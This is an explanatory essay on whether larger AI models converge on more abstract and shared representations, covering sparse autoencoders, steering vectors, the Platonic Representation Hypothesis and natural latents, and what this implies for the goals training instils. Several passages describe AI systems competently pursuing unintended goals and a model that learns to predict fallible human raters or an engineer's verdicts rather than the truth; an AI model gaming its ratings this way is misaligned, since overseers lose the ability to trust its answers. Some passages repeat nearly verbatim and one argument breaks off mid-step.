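# Do larger AI models learn more abstract and more similar concepts, and what would that mean for their goals?

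## What representations are and why their growth bears on AI goals

A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns every input into long lists of numbers, called representations, which it uses to produce an output. Researchers have reported two trends, both disputed, in these representations as models have grown in scale, which means their number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and computing power. First, larger models seem to represent inputs more abstractly, so that an English sentence and its Chinese translation produce much of the same internal activity. Second, models that different teams trained separately seem to represent the same inputs in increasingly similar ways.

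The trends would matter for AI safety because developers don't write a model's goals in code. They train the model on examples of good and bad behavior, and it learns some rule that fits them. Which rule it learns probably depends on the concepts it already has. For example, a model that detects only the word "small" can't learn a rule about small things in general.

### From words to vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each one, an ordered list of numbers that typically runs to thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "bank" can take in the fact that "river" came just before it. A multi-layer perceptron,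 or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the vector *h* after layer *ℓ* as a running sum:

*h*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. If a prompt asks for the opposite of "small", that vector has to change between the first layer and the last into one that makes "big" or "large" likely. Researchers who compare representations usually read the vectors at one layer, and the choice of layer matters. Vectors in the early layers are closely tied to particular words, as are those in the last layers, where the model is preparing to output the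 next token. Vectors in the middle layers carry more of the meaning.

### Features and sparse dictionaries

Barez and colleagues report that a single unit of the network (a neuron) often responds to several concepts that look unrelated, which makes it hard to interpret a model by checking what activates each neuron. The usual explanation is a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have entries. Under this hypothesis, the concepts have to share entries, and each concept has its own direction in the space of possible vectors.

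Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognizable property of the input. On this picture a vector is approximately a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …

where each *φ* is the direction of one feature and each *α* is how strongly the current input expresses it. The picture fits some concepts well. Others turn out to have a curved or more tangled form.

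To find the directions without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse dictionary, most often a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network with two halves. An encoder turns the vector *h* into a much longer list of strengths *z*, and a decoder *D* tries to rebuild *h* from that list. Training minimizes

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. Training produces a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers then collect the passages on which a direction is most active and label it by what those passages have in common.

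Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a related method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. At the word "small", they found many features that seem to respond only to that word, as well as features for the size part of its meaning. They then gave the model the opposite-of-small prompt in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual were active on all three. These are language-independent features, which respond to the same meaning in any language. These features also affect the model's answers. When the team replaced the smallness features with hotness features from an English prompt, the model completed the French and Chinese prompts with the opposite of "hot", each in its own language.

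Here, a feature is more abstract if it covers a wider range of inputs and ignores the differences between them. A feature for smallness, which covers "small", "petit" and "小", is more abstract than one that covers only the English word "small". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

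The methods for finding features in a model have limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Dictionaries can also make a model's concepts look less abstract than they are. In what Barez and colleagues describe as absorption, a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. A dictionary might then show a feature for small insects, for example, even though the model has a general notion of smallness. The number of abstract features found therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

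### Probes and steering vectors

Two simpler tools start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activity. To build one for size, a researcher collects the vectors for many sentences about small things and many about large things, labels them, and fits a formula that tells the two groups apart. If the formula also works on new sentences, the vectors contain information about size. But the model's later layers may never use that information. One way to check is to remove the probe's direction from the vectors and see whether the model's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the model may still have been using the information, because it may store a second copy elsewhere.

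A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. The common recipe takes the average vector for one kind of input, subtracts the average for the opposite kind, and adds the difference *v* back while the model is writing:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

with *α* setting the strength. If the output shifts as expected, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe alone can't establish.

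Steering can test whether a model's representation of smallness applies to pictures as well as words. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that produce both text and pictures with the same parameters. They built a small-to-large vector from 100 pairs of short sentences that differ only in the attribute named. Adding this vector while the models generated pictures changed the size of the objects. Averaged over the three models, its effect was 1.12 times that of a vector built from pictures. Size vectors built from pictures worked less well on text, where they had only 0.32 times the effect of a text vector.

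The 1.12 figure probably overstates the transfer, since the picture-derived vectors were weak to begin with in two of the three models. In the model where transfer worked best overall, the size vectors from text and from pictures point in nearly unrelated directions. Text and pictures also occupy separate regions of that model's activity. The average happy picture lies more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. So a direction for size found in text can control size in pictures, but it is far from being a single feature that covers both.

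Other work gives mixed evidence on whether features span text and images. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes an Anthropic finding that one feature responds to eyes in faces typed out of keyboard characters, in code for drawings and in prose in several languages. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes that work as preliminary, and all of these inputs are text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that similar features activate in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, when it defines a clock and when it describes a picture of one. But the features for the picture came from LLaVA's written response, so some overlap with text is expected. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that in models that place images and captions in a common space,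 most dictionary features respond only to images or only to text.

### Why training examples leave a goal ambiguous

Suppose a furniture shop trains an AI assistant to recommend its compact range to people with small homes. All the training examples are in English. Whenever the compact range is the right answer, the customer writes "small flat", and the other examples never mention anything small. At least three rules fit this data perfectly, and they give different recommendations only for customers unlike those in the examples.

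| Rule the assistant might learn | Customer writes in French about a small flat | Customer with a large flat and a tight budget |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the word "small" appears | Ordinary range (wrong) | Ordinary range (right) |
| Intended: the home is small | Compact range (right) | Ordinary range (right) |
| Over-broad: something about the customer is small | Compact range (right) | Compact range (wrong) |

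The intended concept is the one the trainers wanted the behavior to follow. The over-broad rule is based on an abstract proxy, which is a broader concept that fits the same training data.

Experiments with game-playing agents have produced this kind of error. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent was rewarded for collecting apples in a world with monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present, and "prefer shields" worked as well as the intended rule, "prefer shields when there are monsters". In longer runs, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but still preferred shields. Only apples had earned reward in training, but the wrong rule had scored well enough that training didn't correct it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of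 such failures. In one well-known case, which *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes, an agent's training fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes between models that act incompetently on new inputs and models that competently pursue a goal nobody intended. The shop assistant that overlooks a French customer's small flat looks incompetent. The one that steers every thrifty customer toward tiny sofas is pursuing the wrong goal, and does so fluently and consistently in any language. If larger models do attach behavior to broader concepts, we would expect them to act incompetently less often and perhaps to pursue unintended goals more often.

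More varied examples often help. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and learned the intended rule. The shop could likewise add examples of French customers, which would eliminate the narrow rule, and of thrifty owners of large flats, which would eliminate the over-broad one. But somebody has to think of those cases and be able to label them correctly. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. The training labels are all correct, so "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" work equally well in training. The two rules differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot, so the engineer can't provide the correctly labelled examples that would distinguish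 them.

They also put the problem in general form. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both in every kind of situation available for training. If the two goals diverge badly in other situations, and the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in those other situations. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favor some of these agents over others, whereas real training reaches some solutions much more readily than others. A plausible reason is that connecting a behavior to a feature the model already has is easier than building a new feature. If so, the way features change with scale would help determine which of the rules the model learns.

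### Four claims, and four views of them

One hopeful argument is that AI models will behave well because they learn similar representations. It depends on four claims: different models represent things in similar ways, this similarity grows with scale, training ties behavior to the concepts the models share, and those concepts are the intended ones. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

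Models can be similar without becoming more similar as they grow. If they all learn from much the same web text, they could resemble one another equally at every scale, so finding two alike today wouldn't establish a trend. A model can also learn abstract concepts that other models don't share. Haiku uses the same features for smallness in three languages, but another company's model could be just as abstract and categorize size differently.

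Even if models' concepts do become more similar, training might still tie a goal to something other than a shared concept. Haiku, for example, has features specific to the word "small" as well as features for size, and the furniture shop's examples would fit either. Similarity scores also average over many inputs, so two models can score as very similar and still differ on the one concept that a goal depends on.

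Training could also lead models to rely on the same wrong concept. Every large model might learn the over-broad rule about small things, or learn to predict the engineer's verdict. A developer who compared their answers would then not notice the mistake, because the models would agree.

Researchers have taken roughly four positions on these questions. The first is that models converge on a single representation of reality because they all learn from traces of the same world. The second adds that many of the shared concepts are natural abstractions, which are summaries of part of the world that many different learners would find useful and arrive at. On this view, humans are among those learners, so models end up with concepts people already use. The third attributes models' partial agreement to shared training data, so the agreement may not deepen or extend to human values. The fourth is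 that capable models will pursue unintended concepts, either abstract proxies or concepts people have no word for. Friedl and colleagues exclude concepts people have no word for, because their proofs assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, they write, it may be difficult even to define what an honest answer would be.

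## The view that models converge on one representation of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". In this account, a photograph *X* and a caption *Y* are both projections of one world, *Z*. A vision model receives only photographs and a language model only text, but the regularities in both come from *Z*, so a model that captures either kind of data well enough learns the statistics of *Z*. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), senior author Phillip Isola says that language and vision models agree "because they're both shadows of the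 same world".

Huh and colleagues compare models by their kernels. A kernel is a table of how similar a model's vectors for any two inputs are. Each entry is a dot product, *K*(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ⱼ). Two models' kernels can match even if their vectors don't, since the 40th entry of one model's vector has nothing to do with the 40th entry of another's. If a language model places "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "jellyfish", and a vision model does the same with pictures of the animals, their kernels agree on that point.

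The hypothesis is that models agree, that their agreement grows with scale, and that the world itself is the cause. Strong models with the same training data might instead agree only because they have all learned the quirks of that dataset, and their agreement could disappear with a different one. Agreement between vision and language models would therefore be the most telling evidence, because their training data are so different.

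### Forerunners

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces the basic observation behind this view to work on convergent learning from 2015 onward, which found that networks with different random starting parameters often develop features that do similar jobs.

Another early method was model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another by training a single simple layer between them. If the combined network performs well, the two halves have compatible representations at the join. They could join a network trained to recognize objects to one trained on scenes, and early layers were easier to swap than late ones. The trained connecting layer might itself make up for some differences between the halves, but Moschella and colleagues later joined models without one, pairing an encoder trained in one language, such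 as English, with a decoder trained in another, such as French. Dravid and colleagues found single units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models, which they called Rosetta neurons.

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add an account of what these networks have in common. They also note that their idea resembles convergent realism, the position in the philosophy of science that science is converging on the truth.

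### Three pressures toward convergence

Training searches a set of possible functions *F* for the one that minimizes

average error on the training tasks + penalty for complexity

Huh and colleagues argue that every part of this search pushes models together.

The error term narrows the set of workable representations because each new task rules some out. A model that only has to tell edible plants from inedible ones can represent tomatoes and strawberries identically, but not if it must also predict which of them goes into a pasta sauce. Predicting the next word on every subject people write about involves a great many tasks, so it rules out many representations. However, tasks mostly constrain which distinctions a model has to keep, and constrain less how it arranges them. The set of workable representations could therefore shrink a lot and still contain several quite different ones.

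Model size matters because a small model may be unable to express the best representation. Two small models would then learn different approximations of it, whereas two large ones could both learn the best representation itself. This assumes that a single best representation exists and is roughly the same across training objectives.

Larger models could also become less alike, since a billion-parameter model can fit the same data in far more ways than a million-parameter one. Huh and colleagues respond that training tends to find simple solutions. Developers often encourage this with explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, but the tendency exists even without them. If it gets stronger with size, as Huh and colleagues propose, large models should converge on the same simple solution. According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*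 (2026), work to give the simplicity and task arguments a firm theoretical basis is ongoing.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves perfect convergence for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The proof relies on none of these pressures. A deep linear network has infinitely many equally good solutions, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse changes the representation between them but not the output. Two networks with randomly chosen solutions would almost certainly have different representations.

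But stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, favors one of the equally good representations, apart from rotations and changes of scale. It adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, and the resulting noise acts like an extra penalty on large adjustments, which only that representation minimizes. Two networks of different widths and depths therefore end up with the same representation, even if each receives its own linearly transformed version of the inputs. Capacity and simplicity can't explain this, because all the candidate solutions compute the same function.

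The proof also applies only under narrow conditions. Weight decay prevents the convergence, as *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) also proves, although Huh and colleagues count weight decay among the sources of convergence. Convergence also fails if only one network receives some information relevant to the task, or if two networks see the same inputs but learn to predict differently transformed targets. Nobody had confirmed the prediction about targets in experiments when Ziyin and Chuang wrote. If it holds for real networks, what a developer trains a model to predict would shape its concepts even when the inputs are identical. But real networks aren't linear, so the proof mainly shows that convergence can have causes that Huh and colleagues didn't list.

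### The argument from co-occurring events

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical candidate for the representation that models converge on. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each event produces an observation, such as a picture or a word, and different events always produce different observations. A learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and others random, and has to tell which is which. This is contrastive learning, a common way to train image and sentence models.

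Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that two nearby moments contain events *a* and *b*, let *P*(*a*) be how often *a* occurs overall, and let *p* be the share of training pairs that really are neighbors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given pair is a real one are

*p* *P*(*a*, *b*) / [(1 − *p*) *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)]

The learner expresses its guess as the dot product of two vectors, and it makes the smallest error when that product equals the logarithm of the odds:

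*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + *c*

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two events. It measures how much more often they co-occur than they would by chance. The constant *c* depends only on *p*.

Suppose the world contains only lightning, thunder and birdsong, which account for 20%, 20% and 60% of moments. Thunder behaves exactly like lightning, so the table leaves out its remaining pairs.

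| Events at two nearby moments | Actual probability | Probability by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, lightning | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Lightning, thunder | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Lightning, birdsong | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.17 | −1.79 |
| Birdsong, birdsong | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 0.44 |

The squared distance between two vectors is *f*(*a*) · *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) · *f*(*b*) − 2 *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*), so *c* cancels out. Lightning is about 0.7 from thunder and 2.2 from birdsong. If one learner gets a distinct picture for each event and another gets a distinct word, the numbers in the table are the same for both, so they arrive at the same distances without seeing each other's data.

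The argument assumes that the learners have enough data and training to reach the minimum error, and that both meet the events at the same rates. If writers mention thunder more often than it occurs, the text learner gets a different table. The argument also assumes that dot products can reproduce the table. In the example they can if *c* is at least 0.6, and Huh and colleagues prove that they can in general for a sufficiently smooth world, under a condition they call somewhat strict. The least realistic assumption is probably that every event has its own distinct observation, since a photograph of a storm can't show thunder.

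The result also depends on the training objective. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple model that learners with different contrastive objectives can rank all distances between items in the same order but assign them different sizes. Both would place lightning nearer to thunder than to birdsong, but one might make the gap much larger. Trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions didn't always match its predictions.

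Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colors by counting which ones appear within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs. They used the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between colors to arrange them in space. The arrangement roughly matched one built from language models' representations of color words and another based on human perception. Color is a favorable test case because color words name something that a camera records directly.

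### When similar predictions require similar representations

A separate body of theory, on identifiability, concerns whether two models that make the same predictions must also have matching representations.

If the predictions are identical, the answer is yes, up to a linear transformation. A language model scores each possible next token *y* by the dot product of its final vector *f*(*x*) with a vector *g*(*y*) for that token. These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. When two models assign the same probabilities, the differences between their logits must also be equal:

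*f*(*x*) · [*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)] = *f*′(*x*) · [*g*′(*y*) − *g*′(*y*₀)]

Each token *y* gives one such equation, with *y*₀ as a fixed reference token. With enough suitably varied tokens, we can solve for *f*(*x*) and get *f*(*x*) = *A* *f*′(*x*), where the matrix *A* is the same for every input. This result is still weaker than the Platonic claim, because *A* can stretch the space and so change which inputs are close together.

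In practice, no two separately trained models predict identically. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations, at least when the difference in predictions is measured by KL divergence, the standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. They construct two models that group inputs into the same clusters, one per label, but put the clusters in different places. When both models are very confident, each gives almost all the probability to the right label, and the position of the other clusters hardly affects the output. As they made the models more confident, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity of the representations, scored from 0 to 1, stayed near zero.

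They found a milder case in real image classifiers. One training run placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two models performed about equally well, but the linear similarity between their representations was only 0.55. The representations had just two dimensions, so each cluster had little room for several neighbors, and the models' predictions weren't especially close either. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which fits the argument from capacity.

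*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that models with close logits have similar representations, up to a linear transformation. Logit distance reflects differences in how models score unlikely answers, which barely affect KL divergence. A guarantee based on KL divergence is useful only when the divergence is no larger than roughly the smallest probability either model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that probability is at most 0.00002.

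A model can learn to copy another's answers without acquiring its concepts. Nielsen and colleagues trained student models to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds and whose representations also encoded attributes such as crest color. Students trained to minimize KL divergence from the teacher's outputs classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but probes recovered the attributes from their representations barely better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information. Similar behavior is therefore weak evidence of similar representations.

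These theorems all concern the final layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to middle layers. If two models' outputs match and their later layers don't distort distances much, their middle layers approximately match up to a rotation. The paper also distinguishes statistical identifiability, which means that repeated training runs produce matching representations, from structural identifiability, which means that the runs recover the factors that generated the data and requires further assumptions about the world.

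The Platonic hypothesis requires something close to the structural property, which agreement between models alone can't establish. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection and suggests a more modest reading, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, write that there is no consensus on what models are converging toward. They propose that it is a list of each object's attributes, with only a few attributes per object. Every model would encode the same list, but with its own directions, weights and noise. An object would then have the same close neighbors in all strong models, since those neighbors share many of its attributes, but the models' overall layouts could still differ. This would be less than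 a single representation of reality, but it might be enough for training to attach similar goals to similar concepts, since a goal depends only on the relevant attribute.

### Limits the authors concede

Some information exists in only one kind of data. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully convey a total solar eclipse, and ask how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Models without access to the same information can't converge fully. Huh and colleagues suggest that their similarity would rise only to a limit that depends on how much information the inputs share and on each model's capacity.

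Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He says their main comparison uses pictures and captions that contain similar information by design, whereas most data doesn't translate so well, which is why people visit art museums and don't just read the catalog. The objection seems especially relevant to AI goals. Honesty and consent, like freedom of speech, are hard to show in a picture, so agreement between models about pictures tells us little about whether they agree on those ideas.

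The hypothesis also applies only to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do better with shortcuts that don't reflect reality. Huh and colleagues add that robotics has not yet converged as much as vision and language, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data.

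"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also concedes that some convergence may come from the people who build the models. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favor designs that suit the available chips. Models could therefore converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

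## The view that the shared concepts are ones humans already use

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks models are unlikely to converge on a representation that no human would recognize. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world favors certain summaries of it, that very different learners will arrive at them, and that people already have words for most of them. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes these summaries as "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that a few numbers are enough to write one down. A water bottle contains more than 10²³ molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

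A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. If an image contains a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must therefore start with a short list of things a word could plausibly mean. Wentworth suggests that natural abstractions make up that list.

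The argument shows that humans share a list of concepts, but that could be because they also share a kind of brain. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* argues that concepts depend on both the world and the learner's built-in expectations, such as that patterns recur and that their parts lie close together. An AI would then share our concepts only as far as it shares those expectations. The commenter thinks future AI systems probably will share them, because they are so useful.

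### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one mind is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model contains latent variables, which are quantities that the agent never observes but uses to explain what it does observe. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal account by the same two researchers, gives the example of a list of numbers that Alice explains as rolls of one loaded die, while Bob uses a large neural network. Their predictions are the same:

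*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model)

Alice and Bob can make identical predictions using completely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell therefore require Alice's latent to meet two conditions, which together let her compute it from Bob's latent, whatever Bob's is.

The first is mediation. A latent *Λ* mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known:

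### What survives at a distance

In a 2022 AXRP interview, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that natural abstractions mostly come from information that is still relevant far away. The exact positions of a tree's molecules and the pattern of its bark have no predictable effect on anything a mile away, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out their influence. An abstraction such as "tree" leaves out this detail and keeps whatever helps to predict distant things.

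Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this precise. Draw nested shells around the tree, so that the tree can affect anything outside a shell only by way of that shell. Let *I*ₙ be the amount of information that the *n*th shell carries about the tree. This information reaches each shell only through the one inside it, so

*I*₁ ≥ *I*₂ ≥ *I*₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

A sequence that never rises and can't go below zero must level off. Far enough out, then, the remaining information must be of a kind that passes from shell to shell nearly intact. The theorem doesn't establish that this information is small or simple. Wentworth presumes that it is, since most information doesn't survive being passed along this way.

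The theorem describes the world and doesn't mention learners. Wentworth connects it to them by arguing that their capacity is limited. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict the forest very well without singling out the trees. No real learner can track that much, so it has to rely on summaries, and the useful summaries are relevant to many distant things. As evidence, Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) cites neural networks trained only to predict, in which a single neuron or direction responds to trees.

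Wentworth claims that learners draw on a common stock of abstractions, and that experience determines which ones each learner picks up. People on an equatorial island, for example, may have no concept of snow, but they would recognize it as a distinct thing soon after seeing it. He also thinks that the stock is roughly discrete, so there isn't a continuous range of slightly different concepts around "tree". Pointing approximately at "tree" is therefore enough to pick out that exact concept.

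Natural abstractions would help explain how a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. If an image contains a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must therefore start with a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, and Wentworth suggests that natural abstractions make up that list.

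The argument shows that humans share concepts, but this could be because they have similar brains. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* argues that concepts depend on both the world and the learner's built-in expectations, for example that patterns recur and that a pattern's parts lie close together. On this account, an AI would share our concepts only as far as it shares those expectations. The commenter thinks future AI systems probably will share them, because they are so useful.

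### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one mind must have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model contains latent variables, which are quantities that the agent never observes but uses to explain what it does observe. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal account by the same two researchers, gives the example of a list of numbers that Alice explains as rolls of one loaded die, while Bob uses a large neural network. Their predictions are the same:

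*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model)

Alice and Bob can make identical predictions using completely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell therefore place two conditions on Alice's latent that let her compute it from Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

The first is mediation. A latent *Λ* mediates between the observations if they are independent once we know its value:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*)

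Such a latent accounts for all the information that the two observations share. If you know how the die is loaded, seeing the first hundred rolls doesn't help you predict the next hundred.

The second is redundancy. A latent is redundant if each observation is enough to determine it:

*Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The color of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch gives the color away.

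A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move in one chunk doesn't help us predict how they move in a distant one.

The central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. If Bob's latent mediates, then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once its value is fixed, and so are *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂). If Alice's latent is redundant, those two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

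The converse of the theorem also holds. If Alice's latent mediates, as the setup requires of both agents, it has the guarantee only if it is natural. Alice doesn't know how Bob's model works, so for all she knows Bob might use a very crude latent, such as a complete copy of *X*₁. That copy mediates trivially, because once you know *X*₁, seeing it again adds nothing. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice must be able to compute her latent from *X*₁ alone, and by the same reasoning from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each agent can compute the other's.

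It follows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant quantity. Wentworth and Lorell intuitively expect learning systems to favor latents with these properties. A system with a bottleneck between its inputs and its predictions should favor the smallest mediator, and one whose inputs may be faulty or missing should favor quantities it can recover from any of them. The theorem covers translation between latents that the agents already have, and doesn't show that training produces natural ones.

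### Two batches of coin flips

Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the size of the error matters. Wentworth and Lorell measure redundancy errors with conditional entropy, *H*(*Λ* | *X*), the average uncertainty about *Λ* that remains once you know *X*. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a latent *Λ* mediates with error *ε*₁ and another latent *Λ*′ is redundant with error *ε*₂, then

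*H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) ≤ *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂

In their example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. She knows nothing about its bias, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so *ε*₁ is zero. The redundant latent is the side that came up more often in the first batch. It can be determined exactly from the first batch, and usually from the second as well, unless the result was close.

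| Heads in second batch | Chance that heads won the first batch | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 50% | 1 bit |
| 510 | about 67% | 0.9 bits |
| 520 | about 81% | 0.7 bits |
| 550 | about 99% | 0.1 bits |
| 600 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

For a coin of unknown bias, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so only about one batch in ten has between 450 and 550 heads. Averaged over all possible batches, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the winning side to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

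Neither of these latents is natural in the strict sense. The winning side doesn't mediate between the batches, because a first batch with 900 heads predicts about 900 in the second, and you can't make that prediction if you know only that heads won. The exact bias isn't redundant, because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about three percentage points. But suppose Carol knows that her coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time. Then the type of coin mediates exactly, and either batch reveals it with an error of less than a billionth of a bit. If Bob's neural network predicts the flips as well as Carol does, and some part of its internal activity mediates between the batches, that part must encode which type of coin it is.

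Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser kind of natural latent, which requires only that each of the three variables (the latent and the two observations) mediates between the other two. It is relatively easy to test for in data but gives weaker guarantees. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* states that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, a strict one exists too. The original proof had an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026. Sam Eisenstat's separate theory of concept formation, explained in *Condensation* (2025), has similar goals and methods.

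### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth asks what would happen if developers kept scaling up deep learning without any special effort to give models the right goals. He describes how this could still produce models with the right goals. A model first trains on a huge amount of data purely to predict it. People are part of what it has to predict, so it forms a compact representation of what they value. Developers then train it on some record of what people want, such as ratings of its answers. The easiest way to do well on that record may be to reuse its existing representation of human values.

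Any such record is only a proxy for human values, because raters make mistakes and persuasive answers can fool them. A model could therefore score even better by predicting the rating process itself, much as Friedl and colleagues' code-checking model could learn to give whatever label the engineer would give. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the model to learn the rating process in detail, so that it uses human values to approximate the ratings instead.

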